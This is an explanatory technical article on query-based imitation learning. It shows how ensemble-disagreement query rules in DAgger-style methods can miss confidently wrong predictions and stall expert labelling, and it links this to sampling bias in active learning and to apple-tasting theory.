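# Overconfident wrong predictions and stalled data collection in query-based imitation learning

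## How does an imitation learner decide when to ask the expert?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or program learns a task by copying an expert, who may be a person or another program. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing it down as rules or as a score to maximise, as in steering a car or folding a shirt. In query-based imitation learning, the learner does most of the task itself and asks for the expert's action only where it seems unsure. The method therefore depends heavily on how well the learner estimates its own uncertainty, because a learner that is confident in a wrong action does not ask for help and so is not corrected.

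A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed, or the camera image that stands in for them. An *action* is what the learner does in that state, such as turning the wheel by some angle, and a *policy* is a function that assigns an action to each state. The simplest form of imitation learning, *behaviour cloning*, records the states the expert passes through and the actions the expert takes, then fits a policy that predicts those actions as closely as possible.

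No fitted policy is perfect, and when the learner drives on its own, a small steering error puts the car slightly off the expert's line, in a state that the recordings do not contain. The policy's output there is close to a guess, so the next error can carry the car further out. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy encounters in use is called *covariate shift*.

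*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how much an imitation learner's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in a state from the expert's own runs, and T the number of steps in a run. If mistakes had no after-effects, the learner would make about Tε of them per run. But one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every remaining step, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, that means 100 mistakes, one at every step, rather than a single mistake. For some problems, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

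More recordings of the same kind do not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track the kart can fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve the policy, because the laps were nearly alike and did not teach it to recover from its own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no examples of what to do when Mario was right next to an obstacle.

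### DAgger and the cost of labels

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions in the states where the learner itself ends up. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Run the current policy and record every state it visits.
3. Obtain the expert's action for each of those states. Each answer is a *label*.
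4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

A more general version executes the expert's action with probability β at each step and lowers β from round to round. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, the policy DAgger trained no longer fell off the kart track.

The method also comes with a guarantee. Write J for the total cost of a run. After enough rounds, and with enough runs in each, at least one of the policies trained along the way satisfies

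J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the average error that the best policy of the chosen type would make on all the states visited during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, u stays small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². The proof assumes that the expert provides an action for every state the learner visits. Later methods dropped this assumption to reduce the number of labels needed.

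A *query rule* is a test that decides, state by state, whether to request the expert's action. Researchers are interested in such rules because labeling every state is difficult for a human expert. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) gathered up to 390,000 states in a single round of DAgger in a car-racing simulator. A program can label that many, but a person soon tires. People also label poorly when the learner controls the car, because they steer without feeling any effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues add in *HG-DAgger* that when control switches back and forth between the learner and the driver, the driver perceives a lag in the steering and may adapt to it, which makes the labels worse.

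### Who watches for trouble

Either the expert or the learner can decide when the expert is needed. In *human-gated* methods, the expert watches the learner, takes over when things look bad, and hands control back afterwards. In *learner-gated* methods (usually called "robot-gated" in robotics papers), a computed signal triggers the request, so the expert can do something else in the meantime. A recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), still uses this division, but puts DAgger's plain label queries in a separate category.

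HG-DAgger is the standard human-gated method. It adds the expert's actions to the training data only while the expert has control, so the labels come from someone who is driving. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The resulting policy had no collisions and no road departures. DAgger had one of each, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that there were too few runs to draw statistical conclusions.

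With a human gate, a person watches the learner and decides when to take over, regardless of the learner's confidence. Someone who sees the car drifting off the road can take the wheel even if the policy is sure of its action. This requires constant attention, which people can't always sustain. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) points out that experts often take over late, so the recorded corrections show how to recover from a large error, not how to stop a small one from growing. Human gating is still used, and *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot that learns from corrections collected this way.

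Learner-gated querying is older than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues describe Confidence-Based Autonomy, which Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso published in 2009, in which the learner requests a demonstration when its confidence falls below a threshold. Later methods such as SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, which appeared between 2016 and 2021, combined this idea with DAgger. They differ in when they request help and when they hand control back. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network, a "safety policy", to predict whether the learner's action would differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. When it predicts a large deviation, the expert drives, and only those states receive labels. Zhang and Cho set the threshold at 0.0025 in squared steering error, which marked roughly a fifth of the initial examples as unsafe. After three rounds, the policy completed its test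 laps without fault, and it improved much faster than a DAgger policy trained on equally many randomly chosen states. However, the safety network takes its input from the driving network's last convolutional layer, so neither network has access to information that layer fails to capture.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) kept SafeDAgger's trigger for requesting help but changed when control returns to the learner. While the expert is in control, LazyDAgger can compare the expert's actual action with the learner's, and it returns control only when the gap falls below a second, stricter threshold. This cut the number of handovers by 46 to 79 per cent on three simulated locomotion tasks. In a trial with a real robot smoothing and folding fabric, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten attempts. In both failures, the trigger did not request help although the robot's action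 was far from what the expert would have done. Three of SafeDAgger's eight failures had the same cause. Ten attempts per method is a small sample, but it shows that missed requests can limit such a system.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues combined two signals in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021). The robot asks the supervisor to take over if the state looks novel, measured by the variance among several policies trained on resampled data, or risky, meaning that a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task is low. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1 per cent of time steps, and the algorithm automatically sets the thresholds at the values that only 1 per cent of previously visited states exceed. On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the trained robot succeeded unaided in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Without the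 risk signal, so that only disagreement among the policies triggered requests, it succeeded in 49.

The choice between a fixed threshold and a budget matters when the policies begin to agree. With a fixed threshold, the learner stops asking the expert as disagreement shrinks, whether or not the policies are right. A budgeted threshold falls with the disagreement, so the learner keeps asking at roughly the chosen rate, but still about the states with the highest disagreement scores. A state where all the policies make the same mistake gets a low score under either scheme.

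### EnsembleDAgger

The use of disagreement goes back to Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*. Their learner is an *ensemble*, a set of neural networks trained for the same task from different starting points. Each network is a *predictor* of the expert's action. The learner's proposed action is the average of the predictions, and the variance around that average measures the disagreement. At every step the learner may act only if it passes two tests:

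- the *doubt rule*: the variance of the predictions is no larger than a threshold χ;
- the *discrepancy rule*: the squared distance between the average prediction and the expert's actual action is no larger than a threshold τ.

Otherwise the expert acts. The discrepancy rule is SafeDAgger's criterion with the expert's true action in place of a guess about it.

Menda and colleagues added the doubt rule because no single τ suits every state. A steering error that is harmless in the middle of an empty road is dangerous next to a wall, so τ will be too strict in one place or too lax in the other. The learner doesn't know which states are dangerous, but it has the expert's runs, and a sensible expert keeps away from walls. States unlike those in the data are therefore more likely to be dangerous, and high variance should identify them.

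The first experiment used a pendulum that a controller must bring to rest with limited torque. Its state is just an angle and an angular velocity, so the whole state space can be plotted in two dimensions. The expert was a known control law, and the learner was an ensemble of ten networks. Menda and colleagues tuned each rule to let the learner act in equally large parts of the state space, then compared where those parts lay. They clustered around the labelled states under the doubt rule but were scattered under the discrepancy rule, because the learner's function crosses the expert's by chance in many places, some of them dangerous.

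They then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated the training 30 times, with six rounds each. With the doubt rule at χ = 0.001, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover it. The discrepancy rule led to failures at both settings they tried, τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, and the stricter setting led to fewer failures but slower learning. The doubt rule also produced the better learner.

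The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 18 numbers in its state and six in its action. The ensemble had five networks, to save computing time, and training lasted seven rounds of one short run each. Menda and colleagues tested five settings of each rule, scoring the learner alone and the learner and expert together. For the same loss in the joint score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule. Using both rules always raised the joint score, as expected from a stricter test, and slightly improved the learner at one pair of thresholds.

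Menda and colleagues explicitly assume that the learner is confident only in states similar to those in its data. They infer that low doubt will usually mean low discrepancy, so they expect a loose τ to do less harm than a loose χ. The pendulum supports the assumption directly, since the picture shows where the variance is low. HalfCheetah supports it only through the scores, because nobody can inspect an 18-dimensional space in the same way. In simulated driving, Kelly and colleagues logged the ensemble's doubt at each human takeover and used the average over the last quarter of the takeovers as a threshold. Policies that started in states above it collided 12 times as often per metre as those that started below it. These results show that high variance goes with trouble on average. They do not rule out unfamiliar states in which the networks agree and are wrong, which matter because a learner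 that asks only when in doubt would not ask there.

### What disagreement measures

A learner can be unsure because it has seen too few examples near the current state, so many functions fit the data equally well but predict different actions there. Another label reduces this *epistemic* uncertainty. The learner can also be unsure because the expert's behaviour varies, either through noise or because several actions are equally good. This *aleatoric* uncertainty remains however many labels the learner collects.

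The spread among EnsembleDAgger's networks is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Each network outputs a single action and learns by minimising the squared error, so none of them estimates the noise in the expert's behaviour. To capture that noise as well, each network would have to output a mean and a variance. The variance of the combined prediction would then be the average of the predicted variances, which represents the noise, plus the spread of the means, which represents the lack of data. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this would have suited HalfCheetah, where the expert acted partly at random, but they kept to single outputs because such networks are easier to train.

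States with several valid actions are a bigger problem than noise. Suppose the expert passes a parked car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The action with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which steers straight at the car. Ten networks with plenty of data will all learn that average, so the doubt rule won't trigger a query. EnsembleDAgger avoids this case by assuming that the expert has essentially one way of acting in each state.

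Current robot policies often do represent several options, but a learner using them can then query the expert too often rather than too rarely. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, note that a robot may be undecided between several ways of grasping a cup, all of which would work. A query rule that reacts to any spread of actions would then call the expert unnecessarily. Their system decides whether help is needed by predicting what each candidate action would lead to. The robot then carries out a promising action, asks the user a clarifying question, or requests a takeover if none of the candidates would work.

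### Who acts and what gets a label

The published EnsembleDAgger algorithm has the expert label every state visited, as DAgger does, although some descriptions present it as a way to save queries. The doubt and discrepancy rules determine only whether the expert's or the learner's action is executed, and the discrepancy rule needs the expert's action for comparison. Menda and colleagues say that, unlike Zhang and Cho, they are not trying to reduce the number of queries within an episode. If the ensemble agrees on a wrong action, the doubt rule allows it, and with a loose τ the system may crash. The expert's label for that state is still added to the data, so the next round of training can use it.

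The other methods save labels by tying them to the trigger, as the following comparison shows.

| Method | What determines who acts | States that receive labels |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | A weighted coin toss, or the learner throughout | All visited states |
| EnsembleDAgger | Doubt rule and discrepancy rule | All visited states |
| HG-DAgger | The human expert | States under expert control |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted discrepancy | States predicted to be unsafe |
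| LazyDAgger | Predicted discrepancy to start, true discrepancy to end | States under expert control |
| ThriftyDAgger | Disagreement or risk to start, true discrepancy and risk to end | States under expert control |
| DADAgger | The learner throughout | The share of visited states with the highest disagreement |

In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) used disagreement only to choose queries. Their learner controls the whole run. The method then ranks the visited states by the variance of the predictions, and the expert labels only a set percentage from the top of the list. They make the same distinction between the two uses, describing the earlier work by Menda and colleagues as a way to enforce safety and their own as a way to select training data.

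Relying on disagreement can stall data collection only if the learner uses it to decide when to request a label. In EnsembleDAgger as published, an error shared by the ensemble's policies reduces safety but does not prevent the expert from correcting it. If high disagreement is the only reason to request a label, the same error also prevents the correction. ThriftyDAgger falls between these cases because its risk estimate can still prompt a request in a state where the policies agree.

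DAgger's guarantee requires expert labels as well as having the learner drive. Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger inherits much of this guarantee if its threshold rises gradually, because with a high enough threshold the learner drives all the time, as it does in DAgger. But SafeDAgger collects labels only for states it counts as unsafe, so if the threshold is so high that no state counts as unsafe, it collects no labels.

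In 2025 and 2026, learner-gated querying is used mostly to adapt large pretrained robot policies to new conditions. These policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has such a robot pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board moved from its training position. The robot requests a takeover when the model's internal features differ too much from those of successful demonstrations. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses requests to improve a robot arm at household tasks such as stacking blocks and moving bread from a toaster to a bowl. Ensemble disagreement is now one signal among several. Reward-DAgger instead uses a separate model's estimate of task progress to decide when to make requests, and it is compared with ThriftyDAgger,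 among other methods.

However, both systems still add the expert's actions to the training set only from the moment the expert takes over. A run that goes wrong without triggering a takeover therefore adds no expert actions. In TimelyDAgger, which adjusts its threshold after each takeover, such a run also leaves the threshold unchanged.

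## How does agreement on a wrong action stop data collection?

A learner that queries only when its predictors disagree uses their spread as a stand-in for their error. An exact equation relates the two and shows which part of the error the spread leaves out.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the equation for ensembles that predict a number. Let f be the right answer in some state, such as the steering angle the expert would choose. Let v₁ to v_N be the predictions, and let v̄ be their average, which is the action the learner takes. Each predictor's error then has two parts:

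vᵢ − f = (vᵢ − v̄) + (v̄ − f).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the predictors gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which is 2(v̄ − f) times the average of (vᵢ − v̄). Deviations from an average cancel out, so the cross term is zero, which leaves

average of (vᵢ − f)² = (v̄ − f)² + average of (vᵢ − v̄)².

The predictors' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the *ambiguity*. This equation holds in every state and for any type of predictor, however it was trained.

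Krogh and Vedelsby used it mainly to explain why ensembles work. For a given average error of the individual networks, the mean is more accurate when the networks disagree more. A query rule relies instead on the fact that the variance can never exceed the average squared error, because the squared error of the mean cannot be negative. Strong disagreement is therefore proof that the predictors are, on average, far from the right answer. Weak disagreement does not prove that they are close to it, because the squared error of the mean can still be any size. As Krogh and Vedelsby write, "a low ambiguity does not necessarily imply a low error".

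The ambiguity is attractive because it can be computed from the predictions alone, without labels. But this also means it cannot reveal an error that all the predictions share. If every prediction shifts by the same amount, the variance stays the same while the error of the mean changes by that amount. Detecting a shared error requires other evidence, such as a label, the outcome of the run or a model with different information.

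Krogh and Vedelsby also tested querying by ambiguity on five networks learning a square wave on the interval from −2 to 2, starting from one labelled example. At each step, they drew 800 random inputs and labelled the one with the highest ambiguity. Over 40 runs for each training set size, the ensemble was more accurate than with randomly chosen examples, and the results varied less. They describe the match between error and ambiguity in this problem as strong but not perfect. However, the problem had a single input and up to 50 examples to cover a short interval, so every part of the interval soon had a label nearby. They describe a strongly biased ensemble as the unfavourable case, because its networks compute such similar functions that they agree even on inputs outside the training set.

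### The same bend, round after round

Suppose five predictors steer a car by outputting values from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). The car comes to a bend that isn't in the expert's recordings. The predictors output 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.31, a moderate turn to the right, but the expert would steer left, at −0.40.

The mean prediction is 0.30 and the variance is 0.00012. The squared error of the mean is 0.70², or 0.49. Adding the variance gives the average squared error of the five predictors, 0.49012, so the variance makes up about one part in 4,000 of the error. If the learner queries the expert when the variance exceeds 0.02, the variance here is far too low to trigger a query. It would be the same if the expert also steered at 0.30.

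So the learner turns right without a query, and the car leaves the road. Earlier in the run the predictors disagreed at a junction, and the learner asked for labels there. After the run, the predictors retrain on the old data plus the junction labels. The new training set has no example from the bend, so nothing in the retraining pushes the predictions there towards −0.40. They still shift slightly, because the networks start from new random weights and the other data have changed. Three rounds might look like this:

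| Round | Predictions at the bend | Mean | Variance | Query? | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00012 | No | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00004 | No | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.00040 | No | 0.53 |

By the third round the spread has more than tripled from its first value, but it is still a fiftieth of the threshold. The car has left the road three times in the same place, and the data contain no label for that place. If each run ends at the bend, the car never reaches the road beyond it, so the learner cannot request labels for those states either.

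### What the loop depends on

Data collection at the bend stays stalled as long as five conditions hold together:

- labels come only from queries;
- the query rule depends only on disagreement;
- the predictors' shared error is large and their spread is small;
- labels from other states do not correct the predictions at the bend;
- the learner keeps returning to the bend.

If labels also arrive without a query, the size of the variance no longer matters. Under DAgger or the published EnsembleDAgger, the expert's −0.40 would enter the data after the first run. The label can also arrive by chance in methods where the expert keeps control for a stretch of road after taking over. High variance at a junction just before the bend could trigger a takeover that lasts through the bend, so the expert would label the bend too.

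A second signal, such as ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, can also break the loop, but only if that signal is accurate. *Physical AI* points out that thresholds control how often ThriftyDAgger requests help, which makes the method only as good as its estimates of novelty and risk. A risk estimate trained without examples of a car failing at this bend may be wrong there too.

A single predictor can create enough spread to trigger a query. If four predictors output 0.30 and the fifth outputs the correct −0.40, the variance is 0.078, almost four times the threshold, and the learner queries the expert. With the other four at 0.30, the fifth triggers a query once it differs from them by about 0.35, even if its own answer is also wrong. A small shared error does no harm. If the expert would steer at 0.32, the agreement on 0.30 is good enough, and the method is meant to skip such queries.

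Labels from other places can help because neural networks generalise. A label from a similar bend might pull all five predictions to the left and correct the error without a query at this bend. Or it might move only some of them. If two shift to −0.10 while three stay at 0.30, the variance rises to 0.038, which triggers a query. The loop continues if no state that triggers a query is similar enough to this bend to have either effect.

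The last condition is particular to imitation learning, where the learner's own actions determine which states it visits. If a label from earlier on the route changes the car's path so that it no longer reaches the bend, the accidents stop. But the bend still has no label, and the predictions for it are as wrong as before. If someone later sends the car down that road, it will turn right again.

### Global and local stalls

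In a *global* stall, which can happen under a fixed threshold, the learner stops querying altogether. An operator will at least notice that the query count has dropped to zero, even if the cause is unclear.

In a *local* stall, one region produces no queries while others still do, so the total number of queries looks normal. The steering example is a local stall because the junction still produces labels. Under a fixed query budget, as in ThriftyDAgger and DADAgger, only local stalls are possible, and the number of queries doesn't show whether the learner is querying in the right places.

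Some of the queries the learner still makes may also be unnecessary. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that disagreement can stay high even in well-covered regions if several actions are valid there. The log would then show steady querying, even though few queries teach the learner anything and none come from the bend.

A falling query rate is just as hard to interpret. It should fall as the learner improves, and *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it fell for that reason. The robots attempt a task, try to recover when something goes wrong, and call a person if they cannot. A separate vision-language model determines when to step in by comparing recent camera images with the starting scene, without using disagreement. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile from a wall of tiles, a person took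 over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. Over the same rounds, the share of episodes that the robot's task policy completed rose from one in eight to six in seven. In separate tests of 20 trials each, training on the collected data raised success on this task from 25 to 85 per cent.

Takeovers would also have fallen from 87.5 per cent to zero if the monitor had simply stopped recognising failures, so only the success figures show that the fall was an improvement. The numbers are small and come from a single task, but Liu and colleagues measured the outcome separately from the requests for help. They also exclude from the training data stretches where the policy was in control and failed, so the policy does not learn to copy failures that the monitor recognises.

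With a disagreement rule, a falling query rate is even less informative about a place like the bend. The rate falls because new labels make the predictors agree in states where they used to differ. The bend produced no queries in the first round and produces none in the fifth, so it contributes nothing to the decline. The decline can come entirely from real learning elsewhere while the error at the bend remains unchanged.

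### Sampling bias in active learning

Researchers in active learning, the wider field in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled, knew about the same problem well before anyone used ensembles to decide when a robot should query an expert. Active learners usually choose from a pool of unlabelled examples, and many pick the one for which the current model's prediction is most uncertain. The labelled set then drifts away from the true distribution of the data, which is called *sampling bias*.

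Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) give a small example in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*. The data lie on a line in four groups, which hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the points from left to right. The first group is negative, and the second and fourth are positive. The third is half negative and half positive, with the negatives on the left. The learner must choose a single cut-off and label everything to the right of it positive. The best cut-off lies between the first two groups and misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, for an error of 2.5 per cent.

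The learner begins with a few random labels, then repeatedly asks about the point closest to its current cut-off. With ten random points, there is roughly a one in three chance that all ten come from the two large outer groups. In that case, the first cut-off falls near the middle, inside the third group, and the first query and every later one come from that group. The learner finds exactly where the third group changes from negative to positive and settles there, which puts the whole second group on the wrong side and gives an error of 5 per cent. No number of further labels reduces this error, because none of them comes from the second group. Dasgupta and Hsu describe the learner as "mistakenly confident" about that group.

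This is a local stall, in which the learner keeps querying one place and never queries where the error is. The learner is a single classifier that measures its doubt by distance from the cut-off, so the problem does not depend on using an ensemble. Dasgupta explains in *Two faces of active learning* how a different use of disagreement avoids it. Suppose the learner keeps every cut-off that fits the labels so far, not just the best one. After the first random sample, these include all cut-offs between the two outer groups. Some classify the second group as positive and others as negative, so the learner asks about it. An ensemble of five trained networks contains very few of the functions that fit the data. In the steering example, some networks surely match every label and steer left at the bend, but none of the five is among them.

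An active learner that starts from a poor sample can do worse than one that picks its examples at random. On one artificial data set in *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016), random sampling did far better than all but one of the active methods. The methods that did worse had learned a completely wrong boundary from too few initial examples, and they kept requesting labels close to it.

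In text classification, a learner can overlook a whole group of relevant documents, which Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007) call the *missed cluster effect* in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*. In their experiments on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. In one news category, the classifier found 54 per cent of the relevant documents after 200 rounds, compared with 77 per cent when it was trained on all the labelled examples. Yet 83 per cent of the documents it selected after those 200 rounds were relevant, so anyone checking its selections would have seen few mistakes.

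The missing documents were not especially hard to find. Velipasaoglu and colleagues restricted the learner's choice to documents containing words typical of those already labelled. In the same category, relevant documents were about 15 times as common in this subset as in the whole pool, and the classifier had wrongly rejected most of them. But averaged over 43 categories, the restriction raised the share of relevant documents found by only about 5 per cent in relative terms, and it made no difference to the smallest categories.

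In an earlier paper, *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006), the same researchers, Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, studied how an operator could tell whether the learner has learned a given class. They found that the bias in the labels makes this hard to determine, and they give evidence that no general and efficient method removes the bias. The problem is still partly open. *DEUCE* (2025) observes that many later remedies rely on a set of labelled examples, which is a weakness if the overlooked group has none.

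### How a stall can end by accident

In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) recorded the learner's confidence during a stall. The task was to find mentions of tumour types, which were common in the text, and people's names, which were rare. They built the collection so that no sentence contained both, and started the learner on 20 sentences that contained neither.

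In the run shown, the learner worked only on the common kind at first. It ignored names for more than 4,000 labelled words when it chose single words, and for almost 30,000 when it chose whole sentences. Throughout this time, its predictions about names in the unlabelled text were highly confident and wrong. Its score on the common kind rose as usual, so stopping early would have produced a model that detected tumours but could not recognise names.

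The stall ended by chance, because the learner occasionally treated a name as an uncertain case of the common kind and requested its label. That label lowered its confidence about other names, so it requested more of their labels, and its score on names rose steeply. The steering loop can also end this way, when a label requested for an unrelated reason corrects predictions in the neglected region.

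In a second collection, of biomedical texts, 26 per cent of the sentences with a common expression also contained a rare one. A learner that chose whole sentences hardly stalled, because it received labels for rare expressions along with the labels it requested. A learner that chose single words from the same texts still stalled. Similarly, an expert who takes over for a stretch of road labels some states that the learner was never uncertain about. How much this helps depends on whether the neglected states usually occur close to the uncertain ones.

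The problem is worse for a robot than for a text learner. A text learner draws from a fixed pool, so if labelling continues long enough, it runs out of doubtful examples and has to query the ones it was confident about. A robot keeps encountering new unlabelled states, so if it asks only when its uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, it never has to query the states it is confident about. It can pass the same bend any number of times without requesting a label.

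### One-sided feedback

When the learner queries the expert, it can compare the expert's action with its own. If they match, the query was unnecessary, and the learner could use this to become less cautious. When it doesn't query, it has no label to compare with, so it can't tell whether a query was needed. Tuning the query rule on the expert's labels therefore accounts only for unnecessary queries, not missed ones.

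Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) ran into this problem in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*. Their learner labels the words of a sentence one by one, with help from an expert and from a readily available but unreliable source, such as a dictionary. When the learner is unsure how to label a word, a second classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the unreliable source's label. The learner then queries the expert only if the classifier predicts disagreement, so it can detect wrong predictions of disagreement but not wrong predictions of agreement.

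When the learner misses a query in this system, it adds the heuristic's label to its training data in place of the expert's. In the steering example, this would be like recording 0.30 as the correct action at the bend and training on it in the next round. Brantley and colleagues therefore treat unnecessary queries as the safer error, since they use extra expert labels but leave the data correct, and they have the learner sometimes query the expert even when the classifier predicts agreement.

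When a person decides when to step in, the absence of a correction can be informative. *MILE* (2025) describes several methods that learn from periods when the expert chose not to intervene, treating them as a sign that the learner's actions were acceptable. This is reasonable if the expert was watching and would have reacted. In a learner-gated system, the expert may not have been watching, so a period without queries shows only that the learner was confident.

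The general theory of such problems is called *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each example and sees the true label only if it predicts 1. When this is applied to queries, 1 can mean "my action is wrong here, so I ask". A needless query and a missed one both count as mistakes.

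Raman and colleagues asked how many mistakes the best possible learner must expect to make over T steps if one of the hypotheses it considers is exactly right. With full feedback, the number either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. One-sided feedback adds a third case, in which it grows with the square root of T. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) show that growth at about this rate is unavoidable for some problems even when the learner can choose the order in which it faces the examples. They also note that repeated examples can hurt a learner under one-sided feedback, but not one that sees every label.

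A numerical example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a car makes 10,000 passes through 100 bends, 100 at each, and the predictors agree everywhere but may be wrong at one unknown bend. If the expert commented on every pass, the learner would make at most one mistake. Otherwise, it can ask once at every bend, which may waste 100 queries, or skip some bends and risk 100 mistakes if the predictors are wrong at one of them. Either way, it risks about 100 wasted queries or mistakes, and 100 is the square root of 10,000. A learner that asks only when its predictors disagree never asks here, so if they are wrong at one bend, it makes the mistake on all 100 passes. With 100 times as many passes through the same bends, it would make 10,000 mistakes, while asking once at each bend would still take only 100 queries.

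## Why do separately trained predictors make the same mistake?

In the steering example, all five predictors turned right at a bend where the expert would have turned left. If their errors were unrelated, at least one would probably have steered differently. But separately trained predictors usually differ only in their random starting weights, the order of the training examples and sometimes which examples they receive. They share the demonstrations, the expert, the network design, the training procedure and the camera. An error caused by any of these can appear in every predictor, in which case it can't be detected from their disagreement.

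Much of the research on shared errors comes from image classification, chemistry and language modeling. It shows how these errors arise and how common they are in those fields, but not how often they keep a robot from asking for help.

### The same gaps in the demonstrations

If the demonstrations contain no bend like this one, every predictor must extrapolate from examples of other places. Resampling the data for each predictor, as ThriftyDAgger does, adds some variety. A random sample drawn with replacement and as large as the data set contains about 63 per cent of the distinct examples on average.

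Resampling helps with rare states. If only one example covers a state, there is an 89 per cent chance that some but not all of five predictors are trained on it, which tends to make them disagree there. But if no example covers the state, resampling cannot provide one to any of the predictors.

In chemistry, models of different designs have made the same mistake after training on data with the same gap. An *interatomic potential* is a model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, in place of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes general-purpose potentials of several designs, trained mainly on atoms near their resting positions. These models underestimated the energy of atoms far from those positions and, in a set of 477 comparisons with quantum calculations, systematically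 underestimated the energy barriers that atoms must cross to move. For one model and one compound, a simple linear correction based on a single newly labelled structure reduced the force error from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström, so part of the error was a consistent bias.

Neural networks also tend to fill gaps in the same way. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied why networks with different random starting weights still differ after training. For very wide networks that minimise the squared error, the prediction in a state x is approximately

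f(x) = Q(x)·Y + [f₀(x) − Q(x)·f₀(X)].

X is the set of training states, Y is their labels, f₀ is the network's output before training, and Q(x) is a list of numbers that determine how much each training example counts at x. The first term is an action computed from the labels. The term in brackets is what remains of the random starting function after training.

As the networks become wider, Q(x) approaches the same values in all of them. The first term is then identical in every predictor, and so is any error in it. The predictors differ only in what remains of their starting functions, which doesn't depend on the labels. The variance at the bend would therefore be the same whether the expert turns left or right there. It depends on where the training states lie, and in a small regression problem it grew with distance from them. In narrower networks, Q(x) also varies between predictors, which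 adds variance that does depend on the labels. Kobayashi and colleagues found that both sources of variance also matter in ordinary networks, which their simplified theory describes only roughly.

### When every label is the same

The extreme case is a set of demonstrations with only one action. Suppose the expert drives only on a straight road, so every label is "go straight", a steering value of 0. Every random draw from these data contains only zeros, however many laps the expert drives. A predictor that always outputs 0 fits each draw perfectly, and hardly any function is simpler. All five predictors can therefore learn to go straight in every state, including at the first bend they meet. They then make no errors on the training data or on new recordings of the same road, and they never disagree.

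This outcome is certain for some types of model. A decision tree that can output only averages of its training labels will output 0 everywhere, and so will a rule that copies the label of the nearest example. Neural networks are less predictable. In the equation above, Q(x)·Y is zero whatever the value of Q(x), so the networks can differ only in what remains of their starting functions. If that remainder is large enough at the bend, the variance may still trigger a query. But the remainder depends on how the programmer set the starting weights, and it almost disappears when the starting outputs are close to zero. Some methods add random functions to preserve this disagreement.

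Real demonstrations are rarely this uniform overall, but they can be uniform in one respect. For example, the kart driver's laps were nearly identical, and the policy did not learn from them how to recover from its mistakes.

### The same preference for simple features

Even when the demonstrations cover a situation, they often allow more than one explanation of what the expert did. Suppose every left-hand bend in the recordings has a warning sign and no right-hand bend does. A predictor could learn to steer by the curve of the road or by the sign, and both rules would fit the data. If all five predictors rely on the sign, they will all turn right at a left-hand bend that has no sign.

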